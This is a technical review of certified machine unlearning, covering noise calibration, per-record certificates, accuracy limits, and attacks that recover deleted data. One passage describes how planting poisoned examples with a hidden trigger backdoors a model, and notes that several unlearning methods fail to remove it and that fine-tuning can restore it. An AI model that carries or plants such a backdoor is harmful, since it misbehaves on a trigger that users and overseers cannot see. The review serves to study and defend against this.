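With R = 1, γ = 0.01, M = 1 and σ = 0.1, this factor is below e^(−20,000), so no feasible number of steps would noticeably improve the certificate. Chien and colleagues therefore ran experiments only on logistic regression.

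In that setting, one step of Langevin unlearning removed a record and left accuracy close to that of a model retrained for 10,000 steps, for ε between 0.1 and 5. Descent-to-Delete was less accurate after one step, even though Chien and colleagues allowed it to keep hidden noiseless weights. For 100 deletions in batches of 20, Langevin unlearning needed about 40% fewer steps, but in batches of five it could need more. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), a companion paper, extends the approach to small random batches for convex losses.

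Langevin unlearning compares the unlearned model with one retrained by the same noisy algorithm, and it benefits from the similarity of the two starting distributions. But the developer must have accepted the drawbacks of noisy training from the start. Koloskova and colleagues' method works on a model trained without noise, but it has to treat the original and retrained weights as if they could be anywhere in the ball of radius C₀.

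### Larger networks

Dolgova and Stich reduce that penalty by estimating the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. They train ten pairs of models, one on the full data and one with records removed and replaced, using the same random seeds and order of examples within each pair. They then replace the worst-case gap 2C₀ with a conservative summary of the ten distances, such as a high quantile.

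For ViT-Tiny, an image classifier with about 5.5 million weights, they used a distance of 0.25 for a random 10% deletion from CIFAR-10. The certificate is valid only if the actual distance is no larger than this. Any chance that it is larger must be added to δ, and ten pairs are far too few to show that the chance is tiny. Even if all ten distances were below 0.25, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of exceeding it would be 26%.

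If the estimate turns out to be too low, the developer can recalculate ε without repeating the unlearning. For a certificate with ε = 30 and δ = 10⁻⁵, doubling the estimated distance raises ε to about 79.

Dolgova and Stich's second change limits how many weights receive noise at once. In one test, standard noisy fine-tuning cut ViT-Tiny's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. They prove that, under this type of analysis, the noise per step can't fall below a certain minimum however many steps the developer takes. They therefore divide the weights into blocks and apply noisy fine-tuning to one block at a time while freezing the others. Every weight still receives noise, and the Rényi bounds for the blocks add up to the same total.

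For deleting a whole class from MNIST at ε = 75, the block method reached 88% test accuracy, close to the 89% from retraining. Standard noisy fine-tuning reached only 14% with the same distance estimate. On ViT-Tiny with the weights split into two blocks, accuracy at ε = 30 fell to 22% during the noisy phase, then recovered to 88% with fine-tuning. At ε = 90, it fell only to 58% and recovered to 91%.

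These certificates are very weak. An ε of 30 allows one probability to be about ten trillion times the other. With the same estimated distance, reaching ε = 1 would take about 21 times as much noise. The largest network certified in any of the work described here is ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, for which Dolgova and Stich used a distance of 50 and report ε ≈ 165,000. Koloskova and colleagues report ε = 1 for networks with only about 20,000 trainable weights.

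*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, points out that a deployed language model can't gain differential privacy guarantees if it was trained without them. This rules out certificates that rely on private training, and Langevin unlearning has the same limitation. Noisy fine-tuning can start from any model, but it needs the retained data, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. At σ = 1.1, the noise from one step has a length of about 160 for a network with 20,000 weights and more than 90,000 for a language model with seven billion.

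Some work on large generative models uses "certified" for a different kind of guarantee. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds how often a system fails to suppress a concept it was supposed to unlearn. The method uses classifiers to measure the failure rate on a sample, then adds margins for sampling error and classifier mistakes. If sampling error were the only source of error, 921 independent trials would be enough to show with 99% confidence that the true failure rate is at most five percentage points above the measured one. In that paper, ε is the total margin and δ is the probability that the bound fails, so neither measures closeness to a retrained model.

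## How much noise a certificate needs and what it costs

The noise a certificate requires is proportional to sensitivity, the most that deleting data can change the trained weights. Many methods use global sensitivity, the largest change over all possible datasets. Differential privacy needs this worst case because its guarantee must hold for any two datasets that differ in a few records. Unlearning compares two models that share the same retain set, so it can require less noise.

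### Sensitivity with the retain set fixed

Let f(S) be the result of training on a dataset S before any noise, and m the number of records to delete. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, fix the retain set R and define its retain sensitivity as

RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖,

where Z can be any set of up to m possible records. The maximum covers every forget set that somebody might have asked to delete, so the result depends only on R. It is never larger than the global sensitivity.

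The simplest example is the median. Suppose a firm publishes the median salary of its staff, and no salary can exceed €1 million. After two deletions, seven salaries remain, in thousands of euros: 31, 38, 46, 47, 48, 60 and 250. Their median is 47. Adding any two salaries could move it to 46 or 48 at most, so the retain sensitivity is €1,000. The global sensitivity is €1 million, because if the seven salaries were four zeros and three of €1 million, adding two more of €1 million would move the median from zero to €1 million. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian noise rule multiplies the sensitivity by about 4.84. The noise has a standard deviation of about €4,840 with the retain sensitivity and €4.84 million with the global sensitivity.

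The smaller amount of noise is enough because unlearning and retraining both end with the same retain set, so each can compute RS(R) and add the same level of noise. The results are two Gaussians of equal width whose centres are at most RS(R) apart, as the noise rule requires. Much less noise would not be enough, because some forget set shifts the centre by the full RS(R) and an observer could detect that shift.

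The same choice of noise would break differential privacy. The datasets {47, 47} and {47, 47, 60} both have median 47. No single extra salary can move the median of {47, 47}, so the firm would publish exactly 47. An extra salary of 1,000 would move the median of {47, 47, 60} to 53.5, so the firm would add noise. Anyone who saw exactly 47 would therefore know that the employee earning 60 was absent. The unlearning certificate still holds with ε = δ = 0, because once the 60 is deleted, the firm publishes exactly 47 whether it unlearns or retrains. But the certificate gives the two remaining employees no protection.

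For trained models, the gain comes from curvature. Deleting m records moves the minimum by at most mG/(nμ_R), where n is the size of R, G is again the largest gradient of a single example, and μ_R is the smallest curvature of the average loss on R. The global bound must instead use μ, the smallest curvature for any dataset, which often comes only from the penalty on large weights. The bound for a Newton step varies with the inverse cube of the curvature, so using μ_R instead of μ multiplies the noise by (μ/μ_R)³. If the penalty guarantees a curvature of 0.001 and the retained data raise it to 0.01, the Newton step needs a thousandth of the noise.

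Heinzler and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on handwritten digits, which they compressed to between 15 and 50 features so that the data supplied curvature in every direction. With weak penalties, noise set by the global bound left the classifier close to guessing, while noise set by the retain set kept it close to the retrained model. The gain depends on the data. When they computed the smallest total edge weight needed to connect a set of points, the retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude below the global one on a migration network, but nearly equal to it on a Bitcoin network. The method also needs access to the retained data, and how to compute quantities such as μ_R efficiently is still an open question.

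Some models already carry Gaussian noise calibrated to global sensitivity, and analyzing retain sensitivity improves their unlearning guarantees without changing the weights. Under group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one record becomes ε = 5 for fifty. If the retain sensitivity for fifty deletions is a tenth of the global sensitivity for fifty, the unlearning guarantee is ε = 0.5, with the same δ as for one record.

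### Fitting the noise to the deleted record

Noise set by retain sensitivity must still be enough for the most influential record that anyone could have deleted. Most records affect the model far less, but the standard definition doesn't let the developer use less noise for them. The retrained model is computed without knowledge of the deleted record, so it would receive a different amount of noise, and an observer might notice the difference. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) therefore changes the definition so that the reference model gets the noise level chosen for the request, and the certificate covers only that request. The new definition contains only the upper of the two usual inequalities, although the paper's proof gives both for noiseless training.

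The method trains by gradient descent on a smooth convex loss and keeps one running total for each record i:

Nᵢ ← cNᵢ + (step size) × (length of record i's gradient).

Here c, which is at most 1, limits how much of an existing gap remains after a step. The added term is the distance by which record i moved the weights in that step. By the end of training, Nᵢ bounds the distance between the original weights and those from retraining without record i. To delete the record, the developer takes K noisy gradient steps on the retain set, with noise proportional to cᴷNᵢ. A record that the model predicted well throughout training has small gradients, so deleting it requires little noise. Training itself needs no noise, so accuracy doesn't suffer if nobody requests a deletion.

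If training includes noise, the gradients become random and Nᵢ is no longer a fixed number. Benarroch and colleagues handle this only for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights. In that setting, the prediction errors at each step follow a known Gaussian distribution. The method sets a limit that the errors are unlikely to exceed and adds the probability of exceeding it to δ.

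One experiment used ridge regression on NYU-Depth, a set of indoor photographs with measured distances. A pretrained network converted 150 photographs into 38,400 patches, and a linear model with 1,537 weights predicted the distance to each patch. At ε = 1, certifying the unlearning of the median patch required an eleventh of the noise that would certify every patch, and 98.9% of patches required half or less. The table gives the test error at ε = 0.1 after 800 training steps and 80 unlearning steps.

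| Method | Typical test error |
|---|---|
| Noise fitted to the deleted patch | 0.8 to 3.0 m for most patches tested |
| Differentially private training | 3.7 to 3.9 m |
| Same analysis, one noise level for all patches | 4.5 m |
| Langevin unlearning | 5.4 m |

These accuracy figures come from five patches chosen to span the range of difficulty. An error of 3 metres is very large for a photograph of a room, so a strict ε still greatly reduces accuracy for influential records. Someone requesting a deletion would probably want a whole photograph removed, which is 256 patches. The method also works for groups of patches, but the noise then depends on the length of their combined gradient, which can be as large as the sum of the individual lengths.

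A per-instance certificate doesn't require training to have reached the minimum, unlike the Newton certificate of Guo and colleagues. After 1,000 steps with comparable noise settings, the Newton certificate had ε ≈ 4,000, while the per-instance certificates had ε between roughly 1 and 10. The Newton certificate became competitive only after about 5,000 steps.

### What the noise level reveals

Noise whose scale depends on the deleted record can reveal something about that record. An observer who knows the retain set can work out roughly where the retrained weights lie, then estimate the noise scale from how widely the released weights scatter around them. With 1,537 independent noise values, that estimate would typically be off by about 2%.

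Benarroch and colleagues treat the noise level as public and argue that it reveals how influential the record was, which the certificate doesn't hide. An exact level could reveal more, because an observer with a shortlist of possible records could calculate the level each would require and look for a match.

Randomising the noise level helps little, because the level must never fall below what the record requires. Benarroch and colleagues prove that if the levels for any two records must be (ε′, δ′)-close, every request must receive the worst-case noise with probability at least e^(−ε′)(1 − δ′). When δ′ is negligible, this minimum is about 90% at ε′ = 0.1 and 37% at ε′ = 1.

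Rounding the level up to one of a few preset values works better. If each value is double the one below it, seven values cover all the NYU-Depth patches. The level then reveals less than three bits, and no deletion uses more than twice the necessary noise. When two records share a level, the models released after deleting one or the other are (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-close, so for small ε an observer can hardly tell which record was deleted.

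### Limits on accuracy

Better calibration can't remove the cost of a certificate entirely. Sekhari and colleagues' deletion capacity, the number of deletions m that accuracy can withstand, follows from the size of the noise. For a model with d weights and noise of standard deviation σ per weight, the squared length of the noise vector is about dσ², and σ is proportional to Δ√ln(1/δ)/ε. With privacy alone, Δ grows as m/n, where n is now the size of the full dataset. After a Newton step it grows only as (m/n)². Holding dσ² constant and solving for m gives, up to constants,

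privacy alone: m ≈ nε/√(d ln(1/δ))

Newton step: m ≈ n√ε/(d ln(1/δ))^(1/4).

With a million records, 10,000 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the first formula gives about 2,900 deletions and the second about 54,000. At ε = 0.1, these fall to about 290 and 17,000. Huang and Canonne's matching bounds mean better analysis can't raise the first formula by more than a constant factor. Sekhari and colleagues' upper limit for any certified method is a fixed fraction of the data, m ≤ cn for some constant c below 1.

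Deletion capacity gives only a threshold. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, find how the smallest achievable error depends on n, m, d and ε. Up to constants, the expected excess loss on new data is

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The 1/n term is the ordinary error from learning from a finite sample. The rest is the error added by deletions, which an adversary may choose to do the most damage. This added error exceeds the sampling error once m is larger than about √n. The upper and lower bounds match for estimating an average, but for other smooth strongly convex losses they differ by the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

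The table compares methods for n = 10,000, d = 100 and ε = 1, ignoring constants. Values of 1 or more are useless.

| Method | Excess loss | 100 deletions | 1,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 1 | 100 |
| Newton step | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0003 | 1 |
| Retraining | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| Best possible | 1/n + (m/n)²e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

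The privacy and Newton figures assume δ = 0. A positive δ permits Gaussian noise, which replaces d² with roughly d ln(1/δ). But it doesn't improve the best possible rate, though it often makes a large difference in differential privacy.

The lower bound uses datasets in which a small share of the records equal some vector v and the rest are zero. Deleting the v records leaves only zeros, whatever v was, so the certificate requires the output distribution for every v to be close to the same reference distribution. Suppose that for each of k possible vectors, the algorithm's output lands in a separate region with probability ¾. Ignoring δ, the reference distribution must then give each region a probability of at least ¾e^(−ε). These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so k is at most about 1.3e^ε. The number of well-separated vectors grows exponentially with d, so the outputs can distinguish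 them only if ε is comparable to d.

So when ε is small enough to limit what an observer can infer, no certified method can be much more accurate than retraining in the worst case. It can still save computation, but Regehr and colleagues' algorithm doesn't, because it trains on both the full data and the retain set. Their algorithm is more accurate than retraining only when ε is large, and only by using the deleted data. With d = 100 and ε = 200, it almost always returns weights close to those of the original model. The ratio of probabilities must stay within e^ε, so a run on the retain set alone, with nothing to delete, must occasionally return a random point from a wider region. Weights near the original model could therefore also have come from such a run.

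### Unlearning without the original data

The smallest noise levels rely on the retained data, which a developer may have deleted or never held. Radić and colleagues showed with their median example that the model and the forget set alone may not be enough for unlearning. They also prove lower bounds on how much an algorithm must memorise about the training data to handle arbitrary unlearning requests without access to that data. This may be more than ordinary training preserves.

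Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, replace the missing data with a surrogate dataset, such as public data of a similar kind. They compute the Hessian from the surrogate, subtract the forget set's share, and take a Newton step. If the surrogate and original datasets both have n records, this adds

g · 2mnβ · TV/(nα − mβ)²

to the usual bound on the Newton step's error. Here g is the length of the average gradient on the forget set, and α and β are the smallest and largest curvatures. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two data distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

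With n = 10,000, m = 100, α = 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, the usual bound in the paper is 0.2, and every 0.1 of total variation distance adds about 0.25 to it. A surrogate at distance 0.5 therefore needs about seven times as much noise as one at distance 0. The bound breaks down once the deleted fraction reaches α/β, which is 10% here.

The certificate depends on a distance that the developer can't measure without the original data. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the model and the surrogate, and acknowledge that this may weaken the guarantee. The formula also adds no noise when the distance is zero, even though two finite samples from the same distribution have slightly different Hessians.

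### Unlearning while new tasks arrive

Some models learn a series of tasks and lose access to the data from earlier ones. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, study training that minimises the loss on each new task plus (λ/2) times the squared distance from the previous weights. Old tasks gradually lose influence, so one way to delete a task is to leave the weights alone and add enough noise to hide what remains. The distance from the retrained weights is at most

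(G/λ) · Σ ρʲ, with ρ = λ/(λ + μ),

where the sum runs over the deleted tasks and j is the number of retained tasks learned after each one. With G = λ = 1 and μ = 0.25, a deleted task contributes 0.8 to the bound if one task followed it and 0.012 if twenty did. But the fading that reduces the noise also erases tasks the developer wants to keep. And in a neural network μ may be negative, which makes ρ larger than 1. At μ = −0.1, the contribution after twenty tasks is 8.2.

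Hu and colleagues' alternative stores the change in weights and an approximate Hessian for each task. To delete a task, it adjusts that task's weight change for the effect of later tasks, then reverses it. They tested both methods on CIFAR-100 split into 30 tasks, training a small classifier on top of a pretrained ResNet-18.

| Method | Final distance from retrained weights | Peak memory | Time |
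|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 932 MB | 951 s |
| Detailed Hessian | 0.0087 | 5,679 MB | 269 s |
| Diagonal of the Hessian only | 0.0094 | 1,130 MB | 284 s |
| Diagonal, discarding stored data after each request | 0.045 | 1,114 MB | 278 s |
| Noise only | 0.084 | 974 MB | 261 s |

The order of deletion requests also affects the error. Deleting the same tasks in a different order roughly doubled the final error of the detailed Hessian method when some requests were for tasks learned before an earlier deletion. The correction for that earlier deletion had already affected later training, so the stored information no longer matched the current model.

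Certified noise has to be set by the proven bound rather than the measured distance. In a separate comparison, the detailed Hessian method had a bound of 0.022 and a measured distance of 0.004, and its accuracy stayed close to that of retraining even when the bound set the noise. The noise-only method had a bound of 0.090 and a measured distance of 0.047, and its accuracy depended much more on which of the two set the noise. Hu and colleagues had to estimate the constants in these bounds, so the certificates are valid only if the estimates are large enough.

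## What a certificate implies about recovering deleted data

An (ε, δ) certificate limits how much easier it can be to recover deleted data from the unlearned model than from the reference model. This limit follows from the definition alone and covers every recovery method, including those that use the deleted data and those nobody has invented yet.

### From a certificate to a limit on recovery

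Choose a recovery procedure, such as three passes of fine-tuning on 50 forgotten examples, and a criterion for success, such as 80% accuracy on the rest of the forget set. If the procedure involves no chance, each possible model either meets the criterion afterwards or doesn't, and the models that meet it form a set S. The certificate's inequalities hold for every set of models, so they hold for this one. If the procedure succeeds on the reference model with probability p, it succeeds on the unlearned model with probability at most

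e^ε p + δ.

Many procedures involve chance, for instance in the order of the examples. The limit holds for each order, and therefore for the average over all orders.

Processing two models in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. *The Unseen Threat*, by Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, states this principle for any function of a model. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) use it in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* to cover whatever a company might publish about its models. Tu and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for membership inference.

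The certificate's lower inequality, applied to the models on which recovery fails, gives a second limit:

1 − e^(−ε)(1 − p − δ).

The smaller of the two applies. The table shows it for δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Success on the reference model | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.012% | 0.028% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 96.3% | 99.9% |

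For p = 1% and ε = 5, the first formula gives 148%, which is no limit, and the second rules out almost nothing. Some definitions, including the one Gupta and colleagues use, contain only the upper inequality, so they provide only the first limit. Gupta and colleagues warn that companies may advertise deletion guarantees with parameters too large for the guarantees to mean much, and recommend that companies always publish the values.

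The attacker may know the training data and both algorithms, and may have unlimited computing power. The attack procedure may include adjusting the learning rate after inspecting the model. It may also include running a hundred attacks and keeping the best result, but p must then be the success rate of that whole procedure on the reference model.

The same argument works for each way of measuring depth. For any number of steps k, the certificate limits the chance that the unlearned model relearns within k steps. For any radius η and accuracy t, it limits the chance that some shift of the weights within η restores accuracy t, even if no attacker could find that shift. It also limits the average accuracy after an attack to at most e^ε times the reference model's average, plus δ. In Chen and colleagues' tests on personal details, fine-tuning raised recall to 13% in the retrained model and 57%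 in the model unlearned with NPO. If 13% were the average over many retrained models, a certificate with plain retraining as its reference would limit the unlearned average to about 14% at ε = 0.1 and 35% at ε = 1.

Calculating a numerical limit requires knowing p. Someone could estimate p by attacking reference models, but the attack would have to fail on every one of 299 independently trained models to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. Training that many models would take far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. The estimate would also cover only the attack tested. If the certificate's reference is a retrained model that then goes through the unlearning procedure with an empty request, the attack must target that model, noise included, rather than a plain retrained one.

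### Why the limit is only relative

If data similar to the forget set remains, the reference model may learn the same information from it, as with the two deleted circles. Hsu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and deleted 2,000 airplane photographs, half of that class. Models retrained without them still classified about 90% of the deleted photographs correctly.

A reference model can also perform badly on the deleted data yet relearn it quickly. In a second experiment, Hsu and colleagues used a small dataset of 200 photographs from each of five classes and deleted all the airplanes. The retrained models classified none of the airplanes correctly, but a single pass of fine-tuning brought their loss on the deleted photographs back to the original model's level. This is probably because Hsu and colleagues had first trained the networks on all of CIFAR-10, which includes thousands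 of other airplanes. Even a certificate with ε = δ = 0 would allow the unlearned model to relearn just as fast.

Deleting records therefore differs from deleting a capability. Suppose a developer wants a language model to lose the ability to explain how to make a certain poison, and deletes every document that mentions the poison. If the chemistry textbooks stay in the retain set, a retrained model may still be able to work out the instructions, or learn them from a few examples, and a perfect certificate would still hold. To remove the capability, the developer would also have to delete whatever makes it easy to relearn, and then show that the reference model lacks the capability.

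The two goals are closer when the capability comes entirely from the deleted records. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training examples that contain a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph, which later makes the model misbehave whenever it appears. A model retrained without these examples would not learn to respond to the trigger, so p is tiny and a small-ε certificate almost rules out a surviving backdoor. Many methods without such a certificate do poorly at removing backdoors. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that models still responded to the trigger after several leading unlearning methods were used to remove the poisoned examples. Even with a certificate, someone who fine-tunes the model on the poisoned examples can restore the backdoor, as they could with a retrained model.

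### Attackers who kept the earlier model

The limit assumes the attacker has only the unlearned model. Someone who downloaded the original model before the deletion still has everything it learned. Comparing the two models can also expose a deleted record, as comparing the two published salary means did. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) formalises this as a game in which an attacker queries the model before and after a deletion, then tries to reconstruct the deleted example. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstructions for linear regression and good ones for linear models trained on a neural network's features.

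Linear regression shows why the comparison reveals so much. Let w be the weights before the deletion, w⁻ the weights after retraining, and (x, y) the deleted example. Let H be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the retained examples. Subtracting the conditions for the two minima gives

H(w − w⁻) = (y − w·x) x.

The right-hand side is a multiple of x. An attacker who can estimate H from similar data therefore learns the direction of x. Regressions usually include a constant feature equal to 1, which also determines the length of x. The attacker can then solve for y.

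The noise behind a certificate doesn't necessarily prevent someone from recovering deleted data by comparing the models before and after deletion. Guo and colleagues add a random vector b to the training loss before any deletion. The Newton step then moves the weights by exactly H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the loss and g is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient. Someone with both models and a good estimate of H can recover g, and for a linear model g reveals the direction of the example's feature vector x. The certificate remains valid because it covers only the model after deletion.

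*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. An algorithm ignores its data and publishes a random string of bits, say 0110. When someone asks it to delete the record 1010, it flips the published bits wherever the record has a 1, and publishes 1100. Each string on its own is uniformly random and independent of the data, so unlearning matches retraining with ε = δ = 0. But anyone who sees both strings can recover the deleted record, because they differ exactly where it has a 1.

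A developer can avoid the problem by never publishing a second model. If the training noise already hides the deletion, the published model can stay as it is. Heinzler and colleagues count avoiding the problem as an advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

### Requests that depend on the model

The proofs behind many certificates also assume that people choose their deletion requests independently of the randomness in training, but real requests may depend on the published model. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, security researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and those people then ask for deletion.

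Sharding can fail completely when deletion requests depend on the system's predictions. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of every record, and the developer splits it at random into three shards. Each shard's model memorises only the labels of its own records, and the system takes a majority vote of the three models. The vote is correct when the two copies of a record are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the records. Suppose the owners of all the correctly classified records then ask for deletion. Every remaining pair has both copies in one shard, so the correct label gets only one vote out of three, and the system misclassifies everything that is left. Retraining would split the data afresh and restore an accuracy of about two thirds. Sharding satisfies the unlearning guarantee with ε = δ = 0 when requests are fixed in advance, but in this case no finite ε satisfies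 it if δ is small.

Gupta and colleagues then attacked neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two or six shards. They guessed each record's shard by finding the model most confident in the record's correct label, and deleted the records they assigned to the first half of the shards. If the models had been retrained with a new random split, those shards' models would be less accurate than the others in half of all runs. The actual share of runs was far enough from half to rule out perfect unlearning. Adding modest noise during training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy slightly.

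"Adaptive Machine Unlearning" proves that a guarantee for deletion requests fixed in advance extends to adaptive requests if everything the developer publishes is differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices, such as the assignment of data to shards. The theorem's constants are too large to give useful guarantees in most realistic settings.

Methods that use no randomness, or only random choices made after the request, are already safe. Koloskova and colleagues claim their guarantee only for requests that don't depend on earlier models. But their noisy fine-tuning draws fresh noise after the request and their bound holds for any starting weights, so the method seems to meet this condition for at least a single request.

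Gupta and colleagues also count Guo and colleagues' method as safe, which seems doubtful because the published weights depend on b. Suppose b is large enough to make the first weight equally likely to be positive or negative, and someone requests deletion only if that weight is positive. One deletion barely changes the weight, so it almost always stays positive. Retraining with a new b would make it positive only half the time. If δ is small, no ε below 0.69 allows a difference that large.

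*Forget Unlearning* (2022), by Chourasia and Shah, proves that an algorithm can satisfy a stricter version of Gupta and colleagues' definition of unlearning under adaptive requests and still reveal deleted records. The requests themselves can carry the information. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, Alice posts a message on a public board. An observer has her message deleted, then has Bob's deleted if hers mentioned Bob, or Charlie's if it didn't. Anyone who sees which of the two is missing learns something about Alice's message, even if the developer retrains from scratch after each deletion.

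### People who stay in the data

A certificate doesn't protect people who didn't ask for deletion, and someone else's deletion can expose them. Cohen and colleagues first illustrate this with the median. If a firm publishes the median of an odd number of salaries and someone above the median leaves the data, the new median, under the paper's convention, is the next salary down, which belongs to someone who didn't ask for deletion.

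The median reveals somebody's exact salary even without deletions, so one could blame it for the leak. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that an algorithm can perform once with strong differential privacy, but that leaks almost the entire dataset if the developer retrains after each deletion. The task is to count the copies of each number from 1 to n in the data, then report how many of those counts leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. One record changes the result by at most 1, so a little noise hides any individual.

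Suppose n/2 people each hold a different secret number, and an attacker has contributed 3n copies of every number. To count the secret numbers in a group, the attacker deletes two copies of each number in it. Each of those numbers now has 3n − 2 copies, plus one more if somebody holds it as a secret. Only the secret ones leave remainder 2 when their copies are divided by 3, so the published count of such numbers gives the attacker the answer. Deleting one more copy of each number in the group resets the data for the next question. After n well-chosen questions, the attacker can reconstruct nearly all the secrets unless the errors in the answers are around √n or larger. For a million numbers, √n is 1,000, while hiding one record at ε = 0.1 takes an error of only about 10.

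This attack needs 3n² records. With a modified task, the number of records the attacker must control can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. Both tasks are artificial, but there is evidence of a similar leak in ordinary classifiers. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) compares a model's confidence in the correct label before and after unlearning. Confidence stays high on retained training examples and fluctuates more on examples the model never saw, so the change helps an attacker identify which examples are still in the training data.

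Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects people whose data hasn't been deleted. It requires that someone who knows only the first published result and the deleted records could simulate all the later results. A noisy sum meets this requirement if the developer subtracts each deleted value from the published total. The error then doesn't grow with the number of deletions. An algorithm that publishes the median once and ignores every deletion request also meets the requirement. The definition therefore doesn't ensure that anything is forgotten, and a developer would need to meet it in addition to having an unlearning certificate.

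### Residual knowledge

Hsu and colleagues argue that models can pass as unlearned and still recognise slightly altered versions of the deleted examples. They measure this "residual knowledge" by making 100 altered copies of a deleted image and dividing the number the unlearned model classifies correctly by the number a retrained model does. If the unlearned model gets 60 right and the retrained model gets 50, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still carries traces of the image. In their example, a customer leaves a face-recognition payment system, but the system still accepts a slightly altered photograph of them.

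Their theory claims that some disagreement is inevitable even under a certificate. The first step is a lemma about how likely a given model is under unlearning compared with retraining. Except with probability at most

2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)),

the two likelihoods are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. The exception has a probability of at most 0.02% at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Hsu and colleagues' main propositions then treat this upper limit as the actual probability, which is a mistake. Exact unlearning satisfies every certificate, including that one, and its likelihoods never differ.

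The second step is a geometric argument that treats images as points on a sphere and assumes that the unlearned and retrained models disagree on at least half of it. In high dimensions, nearly every point is then close to one where the models disagree. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, at least 84% of the sphere lies within 0.03 of such a point. The geometry is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, which has nothing to do with unlearning. Two models retrained with different random seeds also disagree on some inputs.

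The experiments lack that comparison. If a second retrained model replaced the unlearned one, then by symmetry about as many images would have ratios above 1 as below. In some tests, Hsu and colleagues also designed the alterations using the unlearned model and then tested the retrained one on the same altered images, which could produce a lopsided ratio even between two retrained models. Their tests with random noise avoid this second problem. The table shows the share of noisy copies of the deleted airplanes that each CIFAR-10 model classified correctly.

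| Model | No noise | Noise 0.0125 | Noise 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Retrained | 90% | 85% | 73% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 86% | 50% | 9% |
| RURK | 89% | 77% | 38% |

Hsu and colleagues' remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model to lower the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set and altered copies of its examples. This pushes recognition of the altered copies far below the retrained model's level. Hsu and colleagues consider this the safer direction to err in, but an observer could still use the difference from retraining, which a two-sided certificate would limit. RURK as they ran it has no certificate because it adds no noise to the weights.

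Of the methods in the table, noisy fine-tuning is the closest to a certified one. On average, it also recognised fewer noisy copies than the retrained model. At noise levels between about 0.01 and 0.03, the ratio exceeded 1 for only 7% to 9% of the deleted photographs.

None of this contradicts a certificate with a small ε. Classifying with a noisy copy is a way of processing the model, so the limits on recovery apply to it too. If noisy copies of retrained models are correct 73% of the time on average, then at ε = 0.1 the average for unlearned models must lie between about 70% and 76%. At ε = 5 it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.8%. If the 9% for noisy fine-tuning held up as an average over many runs, it would rule out any certificate with ε below about 2.1 that compares the method with plain retraining.

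Hsu and colleagues report no ε for the models they tested, and it was probably very large. The settings they list for CIFAR-10 give about 600 updates, each adding noise of at most about 0.013 per weight. Dolgova and Stich used a distance of 50 between the original and retrained weights for the same type of network. At that distance, the Rényi bound for noisy fine-tuning gives an ε above 10,000.

### Recovery attacks on certified methods

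None of the studies described here ran a recovery attack on a model with a stated (ε, δ) certificate, and a brief search of the wider literature found none that did. Zhang and colleagues attacked only uncertified models. The closest evidence comes from Hsu and colleagues, who measured relearning time, the number of fine-tuning passes it takes to bring the loss on the forget set within 5% of the original model's. The table gives averages over three runs.

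| Deleted data | Retrained | Plain fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning | RURK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a class, CIFAR-10 | 17.3 | 0.2 | 20.7 | over 30 |
| Whole class, CIFAR-10 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Half a class, small dataset | 3.3 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Whole class, small dataset | 1.0 | over 30 | 12.3 | 1.3 |

Models unlearned with noisy fine-tuning relearned the deleted data more slowly than retrained models in two settings and faster in the other two, and the results varied widely between runs. Models unlearned with RURK took more than 30 passes to relearn the data in one setting and a single pass in another. Relearning time is also an odd measure of the depth of forgetting, because a model can take many passes to relearn data it already classifies well. When half a class was deleted, the retrained CIFAR-10 models already classified 90% of the deleted photographs correctly,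 but they took 17 passes to fit them as tightly as the original model did.

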